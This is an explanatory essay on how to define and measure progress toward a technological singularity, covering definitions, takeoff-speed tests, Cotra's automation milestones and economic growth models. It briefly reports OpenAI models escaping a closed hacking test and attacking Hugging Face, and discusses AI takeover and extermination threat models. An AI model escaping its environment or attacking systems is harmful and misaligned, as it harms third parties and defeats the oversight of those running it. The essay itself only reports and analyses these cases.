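# Intermediate Milestones for Tracking Progress Toward a Technological Singularity

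## What the singularity means and what a milestone toward it must do

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machines drive technological progress and change is faster than at any earlier time in history. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and economists later asked how such a change would show up in production and incomes. Before a singularity could transform the whole economy, machines would have to do most work, for instance, and factories would have to run and copy themselves without people. Such events can serve as milestones. A milestone is a threshold, stated in advance, that the world would have to cross on the way to a singularity and whose crossing others can check. An indicator is a regularly measured quantity, such as the price of computing, whose movement shows whether a milestone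 is getting nearer.

In 2026 several founders and heads of technology companies said that the singularity had already begun, although growth statistics looked ordinary. Elon Musk said so in January. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered it on 1 January. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said of the singularity at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October, "I believe that this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun" (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

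Altman's remark drew the most replies, partly because of its timing. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed environment during a test of hacking skill and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident was only half of what a singularity would require, because the models had not set their own goals, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI could still shut them down. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word, then tried several definitions and found that the world in July 2026 met none of them.

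### The senses of the word

The oldest known use of "singularity" for technological change comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a sensible value, often because it grows to infinity. If the world's output doubled in 24 years, then in 12, then in 6, and so on, the waiting times would add up to 48 years, so output would double infinitely many times before year 48 and have no finite value at that date. No real economy can do this. Von Neumann's phrase describes how the overall trend appears, and it gives no test for whether the singularity has arrived.

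In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism that could lead to a singularity. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. His definition requires superiority at everything, but his argument depends only on skill at machine design. A system that was mediocre at law or at writing novels could still start an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at AI research.

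Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, emphasized prediction. In a 1993 essay, he expected machines with greater than human intelligence to drive progress ever faster, and he described the singularity, in words that Kahn quotes, as "the point where our models must be discarded". This definition is partly about forecasters, whose methods stop working at that point. In principle, one could look for this by checking whether careful technology forecasts were failing more badly each year, although poor forecasting skill could also explain the failures.

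The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term in 2005 and added that people would merge with computers around 2045. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that these accounts contradict one another. Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which conflicts with Vinge's claim that nobody can see beyond it and with the sudden upswing that Good expected.

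The economist William Nordhaus gave "singularity" its most measurable meaning. He defines an economic singularity as a boundary after which AI makes economic growth rise sharply, and he dates it to when growth passes 20% a year. Identifying it requires measuring output growth and establishing that AI is the cause, but not deciding whether a machine is intelligent.

Clark's lecture shows why the choice among these senses matters, since press accounts differ about what he meant. Kahn reports that he took from Vinge the idea that AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which carries a Reuters dispatch, says he described AI development that outpaces human control. By the autumn, the first reading had some support, at least in mathematics. In October, OpenAI posted 722 papers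 written by an unreleased model on more than 370 outstanding problems, and some mathematicians expected to need months or even years to work through the proofs. In late November, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That is a commentator's report, and mathematics is unusual in that software can check a finished proof line by line, whereas a new drug or alloy still has to go through physical trials.

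Clark's own forecast implied that the singularity in Good's sense had not yet happened. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that he saw at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. As late as 19 November, Zvi, in *AI #195*, treated superintelligent AI researchers as something that might or might not arrive within a year. The claim that the singularity had arrived was false in Nordhaus's sense, since nobody was reporting growth anywhere near 20%. So in the same month, "the singularity is here" could be a fair description of one science, premature for AI research and wrong about the economy.

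Someone can reasonably believe the first and doubt the last, as Clark himself once did. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* describes him, in a March 2025 interview, as "relatively bearish on AI-fueled economic growth". Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about the Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, takes a similar position in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. He thinks the frontier of the technology is accelerating very fast, but he sympathises with economists who expect companies to take a long time to reorganise around it.

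Altman's version is harder to test. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. But according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he also said that progress has followed an exponential curve on which no single moment stands out as the tipping point. A gradual singularity is a coherent idea, but Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed that each new capability can then count as another sign of it, and that it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it.

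Marcus's rebuttal also has a weakness. To show that Good's sense does not apply, he counted at most two feats that current systems could manage, out of ten from a bet about AI he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The count is his own, it predates the mathematics of October, and it tests for a machine that beats people at everything. Good's argument implies that an explosion could begin well before that. Marcus's argument about control is stronger. A person at OpenAI launched the hacking test without the company's normal safeguards, so the episode is weak evidence about whether people can still switch such systems off.

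### Growth, productivity and capital

Understanding Nordhaus's sense of the singularity requires a few economic terms. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. The growth rate is the percentage by which GDP rises from one year to the next, after adjusting for inflation. Capital is the things people have made and use to make other things, such as machines, buildings and software. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital as profits, rents and interest. The rest goes to workers.

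Suppose a bakery earns $1,000 a day after paying for flour and power, and $600 of this goes to the baker. The owner keeps the other $400, so the capital share is 40%. If the owner replaced the baker with a robot and the bakery still earned $1,000, the capital share would be 100%. This is why economists who expect machines to take over most work watch the capital share.

Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. Suppose a baker makes 100 loaves a day, and a second oven raises that to 150 in the same hours. Output per hour has risen by half, but the extra capital accounts for the increase. If the baker instead gets 110 loaves from the old oven by loading it in a better order, neither extra labour nor extra capital explains the additional ten. Economists attribute them to growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that remains after accounting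 for inputs. AI could raise output in both ways. A country could build many data centres and robots, or it could get more out of the equipment and people it already has.

The difference between 3% and 20% annual growth is easy to underestimate, so it helps to convert growth rates into doubling times. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

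| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 9% | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

At 3% annual growth, a child born today will be an adult before the economy doubles. At 30%, the economy will quadruple by the time the child is five or six. Economists call growth of about ten times today's rate explosive growth, and they set the threshold at 20% or 30% depending on the author. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, since an economy that grew at 17% for a decade would be just as foreign to present experience. The 9% row comes from an extreme Anthropic scenario that Clark cited in his lecture, in which American GDP rises from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion in four years. That growth rate, a little over 9% a year, would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards but is still less than half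 of Nordhaus's threshold.

### What a milestone must do

The Collisons had figures to support their interpretation. Kahn reports that incorporations through Atlas, Stripe's product for setting up companies, had more than doubled, new sign-ups to Stripe had risen by 50% in a year, and the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. Some of this could reflect Stripe gaining market share. Census data analysed by the Nasdaq Economic Institute show something similar in the wider economy, with a 20% jump in one-person firms since 2025, but hardly any change in the formation of larger ones. The bigger problem is that the interpretation came after the numbers. If somebody had written down in 2024 that a doubling of incorporations would mark the singularity, others could have objected, before anyone had a stake in the answer, that a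 one-person firm may produce very little.

A threshold should be necessary for a singularity as well as stated in advance. If a singularity could arrive without anyone crossing the threshold, the fact that nobody has crossed it does not show that a singularity is far off. Whether a threshold is necessary depends on the kind of singularity. Good's intelligence explosion could happen inside data centres, so it does not require a robot that can walk into a stranger's house and do the laundry. An economy in which machines do nearly all the work probably would require that sort of dexterity.

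Necessary conditions differ from sufficient ones, and much confusion about AI news comes from swapping them. AI systems that can do the research needed to build their successors are necessary for Good's loop. They are not sufficient, because chips may run short, or each improvement may prove harder to find than the last. A sufficient condition for Nordhaus's economic singularity would be AI-driven growth that passes 20% a year and stays there. It settles the question by definition, and for the same reason it gives no warning at all. (The words "AI-driven" matter, since a small country that strikes oil can pass 20% for a year or two.)

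A milestone must also be checkable and hard to pass by a shortcut. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, gives examples of milestones that failed this test. People once treated chess as a proxy for reasoning, but a mechanical search turned out to be able to play it without reasoning about anything else. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability that practising law requires. A milestone such as "an AI publishes a book" was met in 1984, when a program called Racter produced a book of near-nonsense that sold as a curiosity. The essay recommends using real tasks with money at stake, since these leave less room for tricks.

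Measuring AI on real tasks creates a problem that Second Thoughts calls self-pollution. For example, one could measure the percentage of open requests for fixes in public open-source software projects that an AI system can handle. As AI improves, users will have it clear every request it can, so the percentage will stay near zero however capable the systems become. The share of completed fixes that AI did alone does change, but it is noisy, lags behind capability, and doesn't show what a particular new system can do.

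A milestone should come early enough for people to act on it, so lagging indicators are a problem. A leading indicator moves before the outcome. One example is the length of the software projects that an AI system can finish without help, which can grow from an hour to a month in the laboratory before many firms have changed how they work. The displacement of workers in an occupation is a lagging indicator. As Second Thoughts points out, regulation and ordinary friction delay the use of AI in many jobs it can already do. The capability may therefore be years old by the time the job losses are clear.

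These requirements are hard to meet together. Early signals mostly come from tests, which are only proxies for what matters, while evidence from the economy is harder to fake but arrives late. Second Thoughts considered about ten milestones and concluded that only two met all its criteria, the laundry robot and a top score on the Putnam exam, a mathematics competition for university students. The Putnam milestone was clear, objective and difficult to cheat, but it could not show how soon AI would do as well in the rest of the economy. The open problems in OpenAI's October papers were harder than anything in a student competition, and growth statistics still looked ordinary that month.

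## The milestones that have been proposed

Most proposed milestones cover much more of the world than a single examination does. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) contains an early set, which Vernor Vinge called "symptoms" of an approaching singularity. Automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, until productive work belonged to a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity" and the old prediction of technological unemployment came true. Ideas would also spread faster. When Vinge began writing, a radical idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The trouble that science-fiction writers had in imagining a future beyond the singularity would also spread to other arts. Vinge had heard comic-book writers worry about how to draw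 spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

None of these symptoms has a threshold. Vinge already saw the first in 1993, when programs for algebra and engineering design had taken over much low-level drudgery, so seeing more of it today is weak evidence about how close a singularity is. To turn it into a milestone, someone would have to rank occupations, perhaps by years of training, and specify the rank automation must reach.

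Vernor Vinge was more specific about what people would see if no singularity was coming. A minority at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than a human brain. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Whether this happened depends on the measure of performance. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, though mainly because chips ran too hot, while the parallel processors that AI systems use kept improving.

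Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected the triggering event to be unexpected, perhaps even by the researchers who caused it. Someone could therefore see all the symptoms he listed intensify and still not know when the event would happen.

### Christiano's output test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses only one statistic, world output. "Takeoff" is the passage from AI that has little influence on the world to AI that has an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and fast if it lasted minutes to days, but people disagreed about which events should mark its start and end. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) instead defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some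 complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected the same pattern at other speeds, with a doubling in eight years coming before a doubling in two.

A four-year doubling means about 19% annual growth, just under Nordhaus's threshold, and a one-year doubling means 100%. The eight-year and two-year versions correspond to about 9% and 41%. So even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would mean faster growth than any in economic history.

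The four-year doubling must be "complete", meaning that it ends before the one-year doubling starts, because any four-year stretch containing a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too. If growth runs at 10%, 15%, 22% and 32% in successive years, output doubles without any single year coming close to 100%, and the takeoff is slow. If growth runs at 3%, 3%, 10% and 40% and then jumps to 100%, output has risen by only 63% before the jump, and the takeoff is fast. Even then, people would have two years of very unusual growth before the jump in which to notice a change.

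Christiano expected the slow version, for two reasons. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of a technology than the best version, so somebody builds the worse one first. And a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would change the world almost as much. He thought AI that could produce growth of 50% a year would probably come years before AI that could produce 100%. If he is right, the economy will be in visible upheaval before the most powerful systems exist. He acknowledged nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to the pattern.

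Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this picture in a written exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, with no intermediate boom. He argued partly that institutions would limit AI's effect on output. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed it in an hour would barely affect output. He also denied that near-misses have nearly the same effect as successes, since chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. Christiano's essay had answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, while engineers will be trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied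 that a different process might well give a different curve, but that this was no reason to expect a smooth one.

The output test can also mislead for arithmetic reasons. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts at 1% of world output and quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3%, total output grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. Over the four years before that last one, output rises by about 79%, which is less than double, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate. If the AI sector had only doubled each year, the same economy would have had a slow takeoff.

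A four-year doubling of world output would serve as a warning, since it would be hard to miss and would, by definition, come before the one-year doubling. Its absence is much less informative, because ordinary growth figures are consistent both with powerful AI being far away and with it being close and about to arrive the way Yudkowsky expects.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, has suggested measuring takeoff by physical technology instead. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a "year of progress" as the average annual progress in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft over roughly the last two decades. She then asks how many of these years the fields would advance in each calendar year once AI could do all their intellectual work. People who expect a fast takeoff predict little change while AI improves itself inside data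 centres, then centuries of progress within months or less. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI cannot keep improving itself rapidly until machines also run the factories that supply it, so they predict that physical technology will speed up earlier and more gradually. Many sceptics expect the figure to stay close to one. The measure distinguishes these views well, but no statistical office publishes it, and Cotra does not set a threshold for takeoff.

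### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed of progress. Partly because that percentage seemed arbitrary to her, in 2026 she proposed in Planned Obsolescence three thresholds that mark qualitative changes in any sector.

Three milestones are defined by the share of output that a sector would lose without its people (*H*) and the share it would lose without its AI systems (*M*). Adequacy is reached when *H* first falls below 100%, meaning machines alone can produce something, however little. Parity is reached when *M* first exceeds *H*, so losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people. Supremacy is reached when *H* first becomes negative, meaning output would rise if the people were removed.

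Farming has not reached even the first threshold. If nobody could do any farm work, today's combine harvesters would stand idle and people would starve, just as people would have in the year 1000, so *H* is still 100%. Yet Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines. The two losses add up to more than 100% because most of the output requires both people and machines. A sector can therefore depend heavily on machines and still be far from running without people.

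The farming example also shows why parity should count only AI systems, not machinery in general. Suppose losing every farm machine would cut the harvest by 95%. If robots could bring in 6% of today's harvest without people, losing the people would cut it by 94%, and farming would have passed parity even though the robots could feed few people. The result would be even odder for chip-making, since nobody can make a modern chip by hand.

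Chess has passed all three thresholds. Computers alone would win far more games per dollar than teams of people and computers. A team can draw against a computer if the human defers to the machine on every move, but then the human adds expense and contributes nothing. Supremacy in a major industry would likewise mean that computers alone achieve far more per dollar than teams of people and computers.

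Planned Obsolescence applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production means everything needed to build and run AI systems, including chips, the factories that make them, the suppliers of those factories, and power plants. Cotra chose these two sectors because she expects them to set the pace for all the others. Automated research would produce AI systems that learn new skills from far less data, including skills in mining, electrical engineering and operating robots. Automated production would supply the hardware to run those systems.

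She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and would not be totally shocked if it had already passed that milestone. She expects adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later. At parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands, which she expects to bring supremacy within another year. Counting from 2026, that puts the three research milestones at around 2028, 2030 and 2031. The production milestones would follow as companies installed AI in enough places and built enough machinery for it to operate.

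Cotra's dates depend heavily on the move from research to production. An AI system that learns a physical skill quickly still needs a robot body, and existing factories have to build the first large batches of robots. The claim about research supremacy is also uncertain, because millions of AI researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. But the milestone definitions do not depend on those dates, so someone who thinks production adequacy is fifty years away can still use them.

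The last of the six is production supremacy. Making and powering chips requires such varied skills that Cotra expects AI systems at that stage to beat people at practically any physical task whose result an outsider could judge, such as mining ore or launching something into space. Countries would by then depend entirely on automated militaries, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

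### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) proposes a milestone that falls somewhere before that point. Self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, robots and factories that support it, that could keep making more copies of itself until it reached hard physical limits, even if every human suddenly died.

To survive, such a population would have to repair and eventually replace its own equipment. Growth would be harder. The systems might start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build buildings and power stations. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for scarce materials and protection from disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

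This condition is stricter than adequacy in AI production, which machines could meet by making one bad chip a month. If chips lasted five years, the machines would have to replace a fifth of them every year just to keep the population from shrinking. The condition is much weaker than supremacy, because the population could grow more slowly and wastefully than it would under human engineers.

Cotra prefers this milestone to artificial general intelligence (AGI), largely because people interpret "AGI" very differently. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 more or less qualified. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine, but she found the dispute unproductive. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that phrases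 such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" let people who expect very different futures believe they agree. Asking whether machines would keep going if a plague killed everyone immediately exposes the disagreement. She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find this forecast crazy.

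Her second reason comes from her work on AI risk. AI systems that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so self-sufficiency is close to a necessary condition for deliberate extermination. It isn't necessary for a takeover, as she acknowledges, since AI systems could control the world and still rely on people for physical work. It also isn't necessary for an intelligence explosion or for growth of 20% a year, since either could happen while human electricians kept the data centres running.

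The definition depends on what AI systems are used for as well as what they can do. If AI systems were able to run a power grid but people still ran it, the AI population might not survive the loss of those people. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip-makers to automate almost as soon as they can. Her forecast allows at most a couple of years for delays from regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks, which many economists would find very short.

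Cotra calls self-sufficiency a fairly late milestone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose median date is fifty years away, she suggests weaker versions that may be more useful for policy. One is the number of people that an AI population of a given size would still need. Another is whether those people would need expertise or could follow instructions through an earpiece. The number of people can fall year by year, so observers could track progress long before it reached zero.

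### From automated coder to superintelligence

Other forecasters have divided the research half of Cotra's scheme more finely. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a sequence of increasingly capable systems:

- An automated coder can do all the coding at a leading AI company, replacing its entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also choose and interpret experiments, so it can do all of the company's AI research.
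- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the company's best researcher than that person is above the median one, by a factor of two.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.
- A superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, again at virtually every cognitive task.

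The order reflects a theory about which AI capabilities speed up the development of others. Coding comes first, followed by skill at choosing experiments, which researchers call taste. Better AI researchers then produce systems that are good at everything else. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier work by the same group, turned such a sequence into dates. For each gap between two milestones, the forecasters estimated how long people alone would take to cross it, then how much the AI systems available at each end would speed up the work. If people alone needed four years, and AI made research five times faster at the start of the gap and twenty times faster at the end, the crossing would take between two and a half and ten months. The dates are therefore very sensitive to the assumed speed-ups, which nobody can measure before the systems exist.

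The automated coder is the easiest of the five to check, because it depends on whether a company still employs people to write code, though a company might keep some for legal reasons or out of caution. The later definitions require measuring how far the best researcher is above the median one and then doubling that distance, and there is no agreed scale for this.

The group estimates when the automated coder will arrive using AI systems' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. The AI Futures Project reported that in early 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, cut his median estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. This is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but a threshold that moves like this cannot serve as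 a milestone.

### Davidson's 20% to 100%

Tom Davidson's measure, from a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the time between when AI can perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and when it can perform all of them. Tasks count for more if employers spend more on them. The values should come from a fixed year, because otherwise a task would count for less once machines made it cheap.

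Davidson's best guess was that reaching 100% would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 20%. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He then simulated how fast effective compute would grow as people invested more and AI took over part of the research. The median time to go from 20% to 100% was three years, which implies growth of about 22-fold a year.

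Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* says that Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. It compares gradual progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one next to it but the descent would still be terrifying. The comparison is a useful correction because people in the takeoff debate often assume that gradual progress leaves plenty of time.

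Davidson measures what AI can do, while Christiano measures what the economy produces. AI could reach 100% on Davidson's scale before most firms had changed much, and world output might not double until years later. The 20% point could give a useful but short warning. If the median is right and experts take a year to agree that AI has reached 20%, a third of the warning time will have passed.

### Which of them people could observe

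| Proposal | What it measures | Where the line lies | Could people observe the crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's symptoms | Level of jobs automated; speed at which ideas spread | None | They could see a trend, but there is nothing to cross |
| Christiano's output test | World output | A doubling in four years before one in a single year | Yes, once statisticians have counted the output |
| Cotra's adequacy | What a sector could produce without people | Above zero | Probably not |
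| Cotra's parity | Loss without AI against loss without people | Loss without AI is larger | Only by estimate |
| Cotra's supremacy | Output with and without people | Higher without | Yes, if someone runs both |
| Self-sufficient AI | Whether an AI population could grow after humans died | Indefinite growth | Only roughly |
| AI Futures sequence | Skill at coding, AI research and then all cognitive work | Five levels | The first, mostly from inside companies |
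| Davidson's interval | Share of cognitive tasks that AI can do | 20% and 100% | By testing a large sample of tasks |

Cotra's milestones are the hardest to observe because they depend on what would happen if people disappeared, and no one will remove every person from an industry to test that. She concedes in Planned Obsolescence that adequacy in AI research would probably go unnoticed, since no company would hand its research to systems that could only just keep it moving. She can imagine tens of thousands of today's agents producing huge amounts of terrible code and still advancing the field a little over several years, but she guesses they would get stuck within weeks. Finding out which is right would take an experiment of months or years, and better models would have replaced the tested ones by the time it ended.

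Small trials leave the same ambiguity. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes giving AI agents two very large software projects, with written guidance that had taken him an hour or two. They completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. On a difficult AI research problem they made much less progress, equivalent to between a few days and a little over a week of human work, and spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were poor at finding and choosing ideas. The researcher had picked the problem and built the system in which the agents worked, and on the software projects he also had to remind them to keep going. The trials therefore leave open whether the agents would have continued without him, which is what adequacy depends on.

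Supremacy should be easier to recognise than self-sufficiency, because somebody would have a reason to test it. A company that suspected its staff were slowing down its AI systems could run one project without staff and compare the results. Outsiders would learn of the results only if the company told them. Self-sufficiency has no such easy test. Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere and AI systems do most of the research, but people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

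## What growth models say must happen first

Cotra expects people to keep doing odd jobs in an otherwise automated supply chain. Economists' growth models differ mainly in whether they assume that a few such jobs would hold back the whole economy or that machines would work around them. One of the simplest models also gives a threshold that anyone can check against national statistics.

The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, points out that this need not affect the growth of the whole economy. People need food as well as software, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. Cheap computing transforms the economy only if it can replace these other goods and inputs.

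Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Suppose computers become 10% cheaper relative to workers. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more computing per worker, so computers take a larger share of spending. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use only about 5% more, and the share falls. At an elasticity of one, the extra use offsets the lower price, and the share stays the same.

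### From substitution to accelerating growth

Nordhaus imagines an economy with a single product, which people can either consume or turn into more capital. Workers and information capital make it together:

*Y* = *F*(*AK*, *L*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is the amount of information capital, *A* is the productivity of each unit of that capital, and *L* is labour, which stands in for every other input. Technological progress raises only *A*. People invest a fixed fraction *i* of output in new capital. Output growth is then a weighted average:

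growth of *Y* = α × (growth of *A* + growth of *K*) + (1 − α) × growth of *L*

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, *AK*, rises by 1%. In competitive markets it equals capital's share of income, so economists can estimate it from national accounts. With an α of 0.4 and a constant workforce, 10% growth in *A* and 3% growth in *K* raise output by 5.2%.

Whether growth speeds up depends on what happens to α as the machines improve. In the standard production function with a constant elasticity σ, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is

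α / (1 − α) = *c* × (*AK*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where *c* is a constant. Effective capital per worker, *AK*/*L*, keeps rising, so the sign of the exponent decides the outcome.

If σ is below one, the exponent is negative and α falls toward zero. Output growth then falls toward the growth rate of the workforce, and output per person stops rising no matter how fast computers improve. In the bakery from the first section, even with unlimited free ovens, output is limited by how many loaves the baker can shape in an hour.

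If σ is exactly one, the exponent is zero, so α never changes. Growth settles at the growth rate of the workforce plus α/(1 − α) times the growth rate of *A*. With α at 0.4, *A* growing by 10% a year and a constant workforce, growth is very fast but steady at 6.7% a year.

If σ is above one, α rises toward one and labour stops mattering for growth. Output becomes proportional to *AK*. Leaving aside wear and tear, the capital stock grows by *i* × *Y*/*K*, so

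growth of *Y* = growth of *A* + *i* × *Y*/*K*

*Y*/*K* is now proportional to *A*, so it keeps rising as *A* does. Suppose people invest 20% of output, a year's output is worth 40% of the capital stock, and *A* grows by 10% a year. Capital then grows by 8% a year and output by 18%. Seven years later each machine produces twice as much, so capital grows by 16% and output by 26%. After another seven years, output grows by 42%. Better machines produce more output, which pays for more machines, and nothing slows this loop down. The other two cases have the same loop, but labour limits what each new machine can add.

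With this production function, machines can produce output without any workers only if the elasticity is above one. The third case therefore requires adequacy, in Cotra's sense, for the economy as a whole. In Nordhaus's aircraft example, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, as steam or electricity might have done for other work, but going from one pilot to none makes it infinite.

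The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected productivity to keep rising without speeding up much. Nordhaus thinks that if computers do become that capable, productivity growth will probably speed up more than Simon expected.

### Where the 80% threshold comes from

The third case could in principle take millennia to matter, so Nordhaus simulated it. He held the workforce constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. In the simulation, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, his definition of a singularity, at about the time the capital share passes 80%. A capital share of 80%, roughly twice the current American share, is a milestone that statisticians could check.

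The date depends heavily on the elasticity between capital and labour. For the capital share to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's income to labour's must rise sixfold, from two-thirds to four. At an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent in the formula is 0.2, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 6^5, or nearly 7,800. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 0.5, and a factor of 36 is enough. Economists disagree about whether the elasticity is even above one.

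The 80% figure also depends on how fast capital improves. With α at 0.8 and *A* growing by 10% a year, the capital stock must grow by 15% a year for output to grow by 20%. If machines improved by only 5% a year, output would grow more slowly at the same capital share. A sustained rise in the capital share is therefore a more reliable signal than the exact threshold.

In the simulation, labour's share of output shrinks towards zero, but output becomes so enormous that wages still rise, with growth reaching 200% a year by year 80. This result assumes that all workers are alike. If machines could perfectly replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones, unskilled wages would fall along with the price of machines while skilled wages soared. Nordhaus compares the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who earned a premium for adding columns of figures quickly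 until calculating machines removed the demand for them.

### What people spend their money on

The growth models described so far assume an economy with only one product. In an economy with several products, fast progress in one industry can matter less and less because of what people choose to buy. The economist William Baumol described this problem in the 1960s.

Suppose people buy two things, information and handicrafts, with productivity growing by *h*₁ and *h*₂ a year. Total consumption grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by the share of spending on each. As information gets cheaper, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes by (σ − 1) × (*h*₁ − *h*₂) a year, where σ is now consumers' elasticity of substitution between the two goods.

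Suppose people start by spending half their money on information, which improves by 10% a year, and half on handicrafts, which don't improve. Consumption at first grows by 5% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts falls by 5% a year. After 46 years, people spend only about 9% of their money on information, and consumption grows by only 0.9% a year, even though information is still improving by 10% a year.

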